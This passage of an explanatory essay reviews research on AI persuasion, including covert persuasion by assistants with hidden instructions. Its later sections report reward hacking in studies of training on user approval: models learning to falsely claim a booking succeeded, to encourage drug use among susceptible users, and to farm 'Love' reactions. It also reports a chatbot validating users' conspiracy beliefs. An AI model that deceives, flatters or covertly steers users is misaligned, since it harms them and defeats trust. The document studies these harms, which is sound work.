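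Both results could still be right, because the two set-ups gave the AI different chances to learn about the person. In Salvi's debates, GPT-4 had to write its opening before seeing any of its opponent's arguments, and it had only two more turns. Knowing that the opponent was a 60-year-old conservative might help it choose where to start. In an open conversation of seven turns, the AI could ask what mattered to the person. If so, personal data is most useful when the conversation is short.

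Hölbling and colleagues pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants, and found no overall difference in persuasiveness. Only one of the comparisons, from Salvi and colleagues, involved personalisation, so the pooled result doesn't settle whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports an experiment that researchers in Zurich ran on Reddit rather than in a survey. For some comments, a language model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, and GPT-4o used the guesses in its reply. For others, GPT-4o saw only the post. About 18% of the personalised comments changed the poster's mind, judging by the marks that posters award on the forum, compared with about 17% of the generic comments. The difference was well within the margin of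 error. However, even the generic comments replied to a post in which the person had explained their opinion and the reasons for it.

### Tailoring to the wrong person

Most of these trials measured opinions, but *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured whether people would give away money. Participants read six social media posts, each appealing for a different cancer charity, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

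The researchers sorted participants into 24 types by age, gender, politics and religion. Each participant saw two correctly tailored posts, two generic posts and two falsely tailored posts. A person wrote one post in each pair, and GPT-4.5 wrote the other. A falsely tailored post was written for someone quite different from the participant. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man would see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-wing woman. Participants did not know which posts were which.

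False tailoring made the posts less persuasive in the first experiment (658 people), and correct tailoring made them more persuasive in the second (642 people). Behavioural science students wrote the human posts in the first experiment. In the second, members of the public wrote for people of their own type and competed for the highest donations. GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more money than the human ones in both experiments.

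A static message risks a penalty for false tailoring that a conversation can avoid. If a letter wrongly assumes that a woman is religious, she notices, and it is too late to change the letter. A chatbot that makes the same mistake can drop the subject after her first reply. Better data makes such mistakes less likely in a letter, but even accurate data about a group will be wrong about some of its members, as with the many older right-wing men who are not religious.

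### Values and heartbeats

Two trials from 2026 report larger effects from systems that adapt to the person, but neither isolates the adaptation.

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, tried to imitate the doorstep conversations that had durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. They had 2,877 Americans complete a questionnaire about five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. One of two randomly assigned groups then had a short conversation with GPT-4o, which argued for transgender rights by appealing to the values each person had rated highly. Someone who cared most about loyalty might hear about families who had stood by a transgender son or daughter.

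Support rose by between 0.09 and 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure. Warmth towards transgender people rose by about 4 or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A week later, the estimated gains in warmth had fallen to between 2 and 4 points, and most were too uncertain to rule out no effect. More than half of the participants had dropped out by then.

The control group had no conversation, and no group talked to a chatbot that ignored their values. The trial therefore measures the effect of the whole conversation rather than of tailoring alone, as Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge. They found that participants' views changed more when the chatbot's arguments matched their values more closely, but they didn't assign the degree of matching at random. A participant who talks openly gives the chatbot more information for tailoring its arguments, and may also be more willing to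 change their mind. Moral reframing did poorly in the British experiments, which is another reason to doubt that matching people's values makes a message more persuasive, although the models there didn't have answers from a values questionnaire.

The other trial is closer to what Rosenberg fears. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil width. Each person had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of them, the chatbot received these measurements. Participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

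While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot with body signals 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, against 2.33 for the one without. Over all four conversations, the chatbot with body signals also moved their opinions 0.57 points further on a scale from 1 to 7. That is 9.5% of the scale's range, and more than 20 times the gain from personal data in the British experiments. With 24 participants the estimate is very rough, and the lower end of its confidence interval is 1% of the range. Ratings of persuasiveness fell once people knew about the sensing, but the informed conversations always came last, so either suspicion or boredom could explain the drop.

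One chatbot received both the signals and instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt, while the other received neither. In a preliminary test with five participants, human judges almost always noticed emotional adaptation when a model had both the signals and the instructions, but only 15% of the time when it had the instructions alone and 3% when it had the signals alone. This suggests that the signals changed what the chatbot wrote, though it doesn't show that the chatbot identified anyone's emotions correctly. The chatbot that received the signals also asked fewer questions and made more statements, so people may simply have found it more persuasive because it sounded confident. A third chatbot, given no signals but told to ask fewer questions, would have tested that.

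### What an untailored chatbot already learns

Even an untailored chatbot, unlike a leaflet, can adapt to what a person says. In the water-tax example, a tailored chatbot would start with the widow's file and an untailored one with no information about her, but both would turn to the roadworks as soon as she mentioned them. Comparing the two shows what her file adds to a conversation that already adapts to her.

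Both groups went through Rosenberg's loop of message, reaction and adjustment, so the figure of 0.43 points measures the value of additional data, not the value of addressing people individually. The result is strong evidence against the view, encouraged by the Cambridge Analytica story, that the main danger comes from profiling people, but much weaker evidence against the view that it comes from conversing with them.

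*Ψ-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models persuade other models that are playing people with detailed profiles. One simulated person describes himself as a lab technician, and the persuader responds by helping him separate metaphor from reality. Another complains that protests block traffic and bother her friends. The persuader infers that she cares about practical results, so it stops arguing from abstract principles and describes what protests achieve. In both cases, the persuader tailored its argument to what the person said in the conversation. Access to the full profile made persuaders more successful, but simulated people may respond to tailored arguments more predictably than real people do.

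Comparing conversations with static messages might give a better estimate of how much addressing people individually adds to persuasion. In the British experiments, some people read a 200-word message written by the same model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 2.94 points more persuasive with GPT-4o and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5, around seven or eight times the gain from personal data. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage, but their experiments were much smaller.

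Even those three points may not come from responding to the person. A nine-minute conversation can hold many more facts than a 200-word message. At 0.3 points per claim, ten extra claims would account for the whole difference, and a longer leaflet could have included them. Researchers could test this by writing up the facts a chatbot gave one person as an essay of the same length, then giving it to someone else with the same starting opinion. If the essay worked as well as the conversation, the advantage would come from the amount of information, and responding to the person would have added little.

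The trials also largely leave out the richest kind of personal data, people's private conversations with chatbots. Teeny, the persuasion researcher, suggests in his interview with Kellogg Insight that demographic facts may be too broad to help much. He points out that people confide in chatbots, so their chat histories reveal private thoughts and feelings, and a chatbot could prompt them to reveal more. No published trial seems to have compared a persuasive model that has someone's real chat history with the same model without it. The Reddit experiment used real histories, but they were public posts, and the first model reduced them to a few demographic guesses.

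A chat history could add more than a questionnaire because it contains things that a person would not tell a stranger in nine minutes. The widow will readily complain to an unfamiliar chatbot about roadworks. She is less likely to mention things she has already told her own assistant, such as that she lies awake over money, or that her husband always dealt with the council and she dreads having to do it.

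## How far AI conversations change minds, in experiments and in ordinary use

Conversations with an AI can change minds a good deal, and giving the AI personal data makes them only slightly more persuasive. In experiments, an AI that knows nothing about a person beforehand can out-argue champion debaters in about 15 minutes. Most of this evidence comes from people who were paid to take part in the conversation. When researchers had a chatbot covertly try to persuade people who were using it for other things, it had almost no effect over eight weeks.

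### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (later retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*), ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

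The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human opponents. They put 1,154 members of the public through a four-round knockout tournament and invited back roughly the best tenth. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The researchers also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

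| Persuader | Number | Effect compared with control (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 12.9 |

The coached debaters were returning competitors who had spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with the AI, reread their own conversations and see what it would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. The highest estimate for any individual debater or member of the public was four points below the AI's average.

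### Speed and volume

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made some of the AI models roughly match the debaters' reply length and response time, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

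The slower AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between people and AI. These last two findings are correlational, because the researchers did not assign the number of claims directly, but they agree with the result of slowing the AI down.

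This is a problem for Rosenberg's account of the danger. He worries about a feedback loop in which the AI reads each reply and adjusts its next message. The slowed-down AI could still do that, but it was no more persuasive than a debater doing the same. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who said they relied on facts. AI doesn't yet seem to gain an advantage over human persuaders by reading people better, at least in typed conversation.

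Hackenburg and colleagues give several possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A persuader who makes many claims may also be more likely to hit on the one that matters to the listener. In that case, making many claims is a crude substitute for tailoring. A system that gives the widow 37 reasons to oppose the water tax doesn't have to work out that she is annoyed about roadworks, because roadworks will probably be among them. A long enough leaflet could also mention the roadworks, but she would have to read far enough to reach them.

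Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) point out in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* that the more persuasive models in the earlier British study of 76,977 people also tended to be less accurate. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for almost anyone to check them. Some of what these experiments measure may therefore be closer to manipulation than the polite, factual tone suggests.

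The experiment's format also favoured the AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. Debaters produced about 34 words a minute (54 words in 95 seconds), while people usually speak at about 150. A canvasser on a doorstep would be much faster, and might also benefit from being there in person. Hackenburg and colleagues leave spoken conversation to future work, though they cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

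### Votes, petitions and donations

Those experiments concerned policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues (Nature, 2025), reports experiments on the harder task of changing people's views of candidates. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, participants talked with a chatbot that openly argued for one of the leading candidates. In the American experiment, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposing voters were around 10 points. When the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts, it became much less persuasive.

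The smaller American effects fit Nyhan's view that it is hard to change people's minds about high-profile candidates. Even so, 4 points is a large effect by the standards of a presidential campaign. But it is a change in survey answers, and nobody checked how the participants voted.

A separate study by Hackenburg and other colleagues, *AI can persuade people to take political actions* (PNAS, 2026), found that AI could get people to sign petitions and donate money. But its effects on attitudes and actions were uncorrelated, and conversations packed with information, which worked best for changing opinions, were less effective at producing action. A large change in opinion is therefore a poor guide to whether people will sign, donate or vote, and a chatbot that barely changes opinions might still get people to act.

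Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used this finding in their fourth experiment. They hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, about three times as much. Most participants had little reason to hold on to such a small bonus, so the result might not carry over to a monthly direct debit.

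The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants from all four experiments again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated the policies, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder small enough to be chance. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and those who had talked to the AI or a canvasser no longer gave detectably more of it. The AI's remaining effect of about two points is some evidence that people had changed their minds and weren't just being agreeable. But a campaign that wanted the full effect would have to talk to people shortly before they voted, or keep talking to them.

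### Persuading strangers without their consent

The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView took place outside a survey, among people who did not know they were taking part. From late 2024 to early 2025, AI-run accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Personalised comments changed the poster's mind about 18% of the time, generic comments about 17%, and comments in the style of the forum's own users about 9%. The researchers put these rates at roughly three to six times the rate for ordinary human comments.

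The experiment had serious ethical faults. The forum banned undisclosed AI, and the researchers did not tell its users or moderators about the experiment until it was over. Besides the account that posed as a rape victim, one claimed to be a trauma counsellor and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. A university ethics committee had advised them to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. They did not consult the committee again before switching to arguments based on personal information about each user. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

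The evidence is therefore a withdrawn draft. The accounts both argued and lied about who was speaking, so the draft can't show how much each contributed to their success. The experiment does suggest that AI can persuade people who aren't paid to listen, although everyone who posts on that forum has asked others to argue with them.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested what happens when people haven't asked for an argument. They built a working assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email to use it. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Participants who already used another AI could import a file of their preferences, so the assistant knew something about them from the start.

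The experiment went as follows.

1. *Getting used to the assistant.* For four weeks, participants used it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their trust in it rose slightly.
2. *Random assignment.* The researchers divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first, of 1,422 people, got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632, got the same assistant without the instruction.
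3. *Ordinary use.* For eight weeks, the researchers paid everyone $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, about anything they liked. If a conversation in the first group turned to jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, the assistant was to add a sentence or two for or against basic income, at most once per conversation. Otherwise it was to leave the subject alone.
4. *An open argument.* At the end, everyone answered three questions about basic income. The third group then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while the others chatted about autumn. Everyone answered the questions again.

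The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is easy to bring into everyday conversations about work and money. They expected nearly everyone in the first group to see the assistant mention it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. After eight weeks, 40% of the first group had still never seen their covertly persuasive assistant mention basic income.

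The hidden instruction moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. That is about as much as one campaign advertisement moved a candidate's rating in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's experiments. The open conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much as the hidden instruction. In a hypothetical ballot on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden instruction would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero, and the open conversation by 21 points. There was no sign in weekly surveys that the hidden instruction's effect was building up over time.

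In a separate test before the launch, the two models behind the assistant moved people's views of basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single open conversation, so a lack of persuasive ability does not explain the result.

### Correcting for exposure

The 0.034 figure is an average over everyone in the first group, including those whom the assistant never tried to persuade. To estimate the effect on the people it reached, the researchers divided this figure by the share who were treated. They counted people as treated only if the assistant had argued its assigned side in at least one conversation, because it sometimes mentioned basic income without taking that side. By this stricter measure, the hidden instruction raised the share treated by 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey.

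Suppose the instruction had no effect on the other 49%. If *x* is the effect on the people it reached, then

0.034 = 0.51 × *x* + 0.49 × 0

This gives *x* = 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.067. The published figure, from unrounded numbers, is 0.068. (If a neutral mention also moved a few people, the true figure is slightly lower.)

Hidden persuasion had roughly a tenth of the effect of open persuasion, for two reasons. The hidden arguments failed to reach about half the group, which accounts for a factor of about two. They also had less effect on the people they did reach, which accounts for a factor of about five. If they had moved those people by 0.36, as much as the open conversation did, the average over the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. The actual average was less than a fifth of that.

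More exposure didn't make persuasion more effective either. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many chances they would give the assistant to persuade them. The third of the group with the highest predictions later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the lowest, but their views moved no further.

One likely reason for the weak effect is that the assistant had little room to argue. Its sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. If persuasion depends largely on the number of claims, a passing remark will do little, however well it fits the conversation. An assistant that hides its aim can't make many claims, because someone asking about a tax form would soon notice if it made 37 claims about basic income.

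Another reason is timing. The survey measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but a person might have seen the hidden argument weeks earlier. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, an effect fell from 13 points to 5 within a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, after a month it would be 0.36 × 5 ÷ 13, or about 0.14 standard deviations. That is only twice the corrected figure for hidden persuasion, so the comparison probably exaggerates the lasting difference. The researchers who ran the survey had planned another four weeks later, which would have helped to settle this, but they cancelled it because the first result was so small. Among people who had given the assistant an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the corrected effect of hidden persuasion was 0.14, about two fifths of the open conversation's. Fading therefore seems to be only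 part of the explanation, although these people were not chosen at random.

In a shorter experiment on the same platform, run before the main trial, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They secretly instructed it to argue to half of the participants that social media is good for mental health, while it gave the rest a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by about nine weeks after the instruction ended it was too small to detect. Hidden persuasion can evidently work quite well if the user is already talking about the subject. It did badly on basic income because the assistant had to wait for an opening and then say very little.

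### What users noticed

Despite the assistant's restraint, people in the hidden-instruction group agreed slightly more than the control group that it was trying to persuade them (by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by about 0.12 points). They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or to recommend it to a friend. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that a company trying this on its customers would suffer commercially.

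The hidden persuasion seems to have done little to put users off. Trust in the assistant did not fall, and people sent about as many messages as the control group. However, the researchers were paying for ten conversations a week, so the number of messages is a weak test of whether customers would leave. Ratings of how much the assistant was trying to persuade shifted by an eighth of a point on average, which doesn't mean that many people worked out what was happening. The open persuader was far more obvious, and its ratings exceeded its control group's by more than ten times as much. Outsiders would have a better chance than users of catching a hidden slant, because they can put the same question to a chatbot repeatedly and compare the answers.

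The experiment's limits could bias its result in either direction. Persuasion was probably easier than it would be in practice because the subject was obscure and had attracted support from both parties, the participants were paid to keep talking, and the researchers changed the platform to create more openings for persuasion. They expect an even smaller effect in a prominent election.

Other features of the experiment may have limited the persuasive effect. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction mild and used no other method, whereas a company could also train its model to be more persuasive or have it draw on slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material. The instruction also didn't tell the assistant to learn which arguments had worked on a particular person, so the experiment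 did not test a system that does this over months.

A small effect can still matter to whoever controls a popular assistant. In the earlier example, the company that slanted its chatbot gained 100,000 votes by moving each of 10 million voters by one percentage point. The estimated effect on the imaginary ballot on basic income was also one point, but its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the figure is too uncertain to rely on. Still, the experiment gives more support to the fear of a small push applied to everyone than to the fear of an assistant that takes over individual people's minds.

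### How often elections come up

A company can avoid having to find openings by waiting for users to raise politics themselves, but this seems to be rare for most of the year. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in late September. In the United States, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined, but only 0.51% were about elections or voting. About 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, which would be around 25 conversations in a sample of that size.

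*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found a similar pattern in Anthropic's data for April and May. Politics was the main subject of about half a percent of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of these conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primaries in May, politics' share of conversations was about a fifth higher than it otherwise would have been.

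About 0.7% of conversations on Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's own platform concerned the midterms. Abortion came up in 0.04% and immigration in 0.3%, so a hidden instruction about either would have had even fewer opportunities to take effect than one about basic income.

These shares make the number of people involved look smaller than it is. Someone who has ten conversations a week, of which 0.51% are about elections, will have an election conversation roughly every 20 weeks. At that rate, a large share of users would ask at least one question in the months before an election, so these shares are compatible with the estimate that about a quarter of eligible voters have consulted a chatbot about a candidate. The figures describe only Claude's users, who may differ from the larger public that uses ChatGPT.

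Interest also rises sharply just before an election. In 2024, elections made up less than 0.5% of activity across Anthropic's products, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the American vote, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*. The rise was much steeper in 2026. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting. That is about ten times the September share, which Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had cited as evidence that such conversations are rare.

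Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But when the vote was for a judge or on a ballot measure, Anthropic found that users asked far more often for help comparing the choices or settling on one. A voter who asks about an unfamiliar judge on the morning of the election immediately gives the AI a chance to influence their vote, whereas such a chance often took weeks to arise for the AI with the hidden instruction. The voter will also cast their ballot before the answer's effect has had much time to fade.

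## Systems that exploit a person's weaknesses over time

In the persuasion experiments, someone always wanted a particular result, such as a vote, a donation or more support for basic income. A system can also harm a person when nobody wants a particular result. Suppose the company behind the widow's assistant doesn't care about the water tax and trains the assistant only to earn her approval. If she approves most when it agrees that her children neglect her, it may learn to keep telling her so. This mechanism is the least like propaganda of any in this dispute, because there is no propagandist and no message for an audience.

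### How training on approval can teach manipulation

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, which makes the chatbots more likely to give the kinds of reply that people rate highly. Most of these ratings used to come from paid raters following guidelines. Ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up, are free and show which replies users like, but those replies can include flattery and lies.

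In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what could happen when a chatbot is trained on its users' ratings. They took a small open model that already had safety training, used other language models to play its users and rate its replies, retrained it on the ratings, and repeated the process. In one scenario, the user wanted to book a trip but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to go back to drugs or violence, and gave it a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

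Not all real therapy users would reward such encouragement, so the researchers also tried a version in which only 2% did. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave the other 98% sensible advice.

Some invented numbers show why a small minority is enough. Suppose a harmful reply gains one thumbs-up from each susceptible user and loses one from each of the others. Among 100 users, giving everyone the harmful reply changes the total by 2 − 98 = −96, so a model that can't tell users apart learns to avoid it. Giving it only to the two susceptible users changes the total by +2. More generally, if *q* is the share of susceptible users, *a* the approval gained from each of them and *b* the approval lost from each of the others, harming everyone pays only when

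*qa* > (1 − *q*)*b*

A system gains approval by harming only the susceptible users whenever *qa* is above zero, however small *q* is. This is the same benefit of tailoring described earlier, except that the gain is in approval rather than persuasion.

The usual safeguards did not work well. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. When another model filtered out the worst conversations before each round of training, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of travelling. When 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy model did no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

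All of this happened in a simulation, and the model's exchanges with users lasted only one or two turns. The model learned to recognise a type of person, but it did not learn to discover one person's weaknesses over months. The researchers tried training it on conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse.

### What real users have shown since

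Meta later tried similar training with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the company's chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the heart symbols that users can attach to a reply. The version with the strongest incentive received 28% more hearts than the original, a rise from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model's average helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell.

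The model also learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes in reply after reply, because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. This confirms that training on real approval can teach a model to game the signal, but saying goodbye early is harmless compared with encouraging drug use. Han and colleagues did not report whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, so the most worrying result from the simulation remains untested on real people.

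Records of ordinary use show a more serious problem, though not its cause. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgements, or take over personal decisions. The potential to distort beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if users had 100 million conversations daily. In some of these, Claude told users that their suspicions of an organised plot against them were "CONFIRMED", and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof.

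About one in 2,000 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Other users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, and one summary of such conversations includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that trained on those ratings without correction would reward the behaviour it should want to remove. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found that it sometimes preferred the more harmful reply. Their study doesn't show that training on approval made Claude behave this way. Claude may have been agreeing with whatever it was told, as chatbots often do, without learning anything about the person it was talking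 to.

### Experiments with a hidden aim

Researchers have to give a system an aim that conflicts with the user's interests to find out whether manipulation can make people choose badly. Sabour, Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and 233 participants in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). Participants made either consumer choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to respond to criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful trackers included one that probably didn't exist and one with a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

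Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One chatbot tried to help. A second had secret instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics.

| Chatbot | Moved to a harmful financial option | Moved to a harmful emotional option |
|---|---|---|
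| Helpful | 28% or 36% | 13% |
| Hidden aim | 61% or 62% | 42% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 60% | 42% |

(The paper gives two different figures for two of the cells.) The hidden aim had a large effect, and the list of tactics added almost nothing. Most people still found the manipulative chatbots helpful. Even in the financial problems, where suspicion was most common, only 13% of people who talked to the second chatbot and 29% who talked to the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted.

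These effects are much larger than those on political opinions, but the choices were easier to influence because the products were imaginary and unbranded, and participants risked no money of their own. A shopper with a real budget could read reviews or ask a friend. All three chatbots knew the participants' personality traits, so the experiment doesn't show whether that knowledge helped. It does show that people may follow bad advice from an assistant they think is on their side, and the widow might do the same.

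The much larger Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues came closer to real stakes by asking people to give up part of a bonus. Extra manipulative tactics often made no difference, and the results depended on the subject. Talking to the AI, instead of reading one-sided cards, detectably changed whether people put up money only in the investment task. In the health task, the AI that had no instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The cards in that task looked like customer reviews, which may have made them unusually persuasive, and participants found the AI repetitive. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, so a model that passes a test on British voters could still be dangerous to Indian investors.

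In both studies, the chatbot had only one conversation on each problem, which did not give it time to find out what a particular person was afraid of. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the subjects still to be studied.

### What happens over days and weeks

People seem willing to tell a chatbot a great deal. Anna Gausen of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that, in experiments with 16,000 people who had a reason to keep information from an AI, AI was better than humans at getting it out of them (*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, 2025). A friendly assistant that someone uses every day would not need that skill, because its user has no reason to hold back.

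AISI and the University of Oxford ran the most informative trial of the effects of daily contact with an AI. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers set the AI's friendliness by directly adjusting the model's internal calculations. The settings ranged from cold and formal to one where the AI joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user's life. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

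At first, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the friendly versions also showed more attachment, reporting about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the early stages of dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less.

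They found this pattern of rising sadness and falling enjoyment in 23% of participants. The friendly versions produced one extra case for every 23 people who used them instead of the cold ones. When people also talked about personal matters instead of politics, the figure was one in 11. The one-in-23 figure is a difference of about 4 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 25% with the friendly versions and 21% with the cold ones. Most people with this pattern would therefore probably have shown it however friendly the AI was. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access. The pattern is a warning sign, but it doesn't establish that a quarter of users were addicted.

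The month of conversations did not detectably improve wellbeing. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations), but no worse than people who had only one conversation. The study is therefore better evidence that these conversations waste time than that they do harm.

Attachment peaked at a moderate setting of the dial, not at the friendliest one, and the typical model released in 2025 was slightly below that setting. A company that tuned its assistant to what users liked best in their first conversation would end up close to the setting that produced the most attachment, even if it had no plan to make people dependent. Gausen makes the same point about training on short-term preferences generally.

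Giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to enjoyment or wellbeing. Memory made people see the AI as slightly more like a friend, but a friendly manner had a much larger effect. Even when the AI remembered nothing about them, people found the friendly versions more personalised.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) then tested personalisation more thoroughly in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's AI received summaries of their earlier conversations. Another group's AI received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their personality and life, and a third group's AI received no information about them. People in all three groups felt closer to the AI each day, at about the same rate.

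The two kinds of personal data had some different effects. People whose AI remembered their conversations increased how much personal information they shared faster than the group with no personalisation, although they didn't report feeling more open. After five days, both of these groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice, but the group whose AI used the questionnaire didn't show this decline. One possible reason is that an AI seems more like a friend when it recalls yesterday's conversation than when it recites facts from a form. At the first session, however, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the AI's advice. The memory group's AI had nothing to remember yet, so the instructions to personalise may have put people off.

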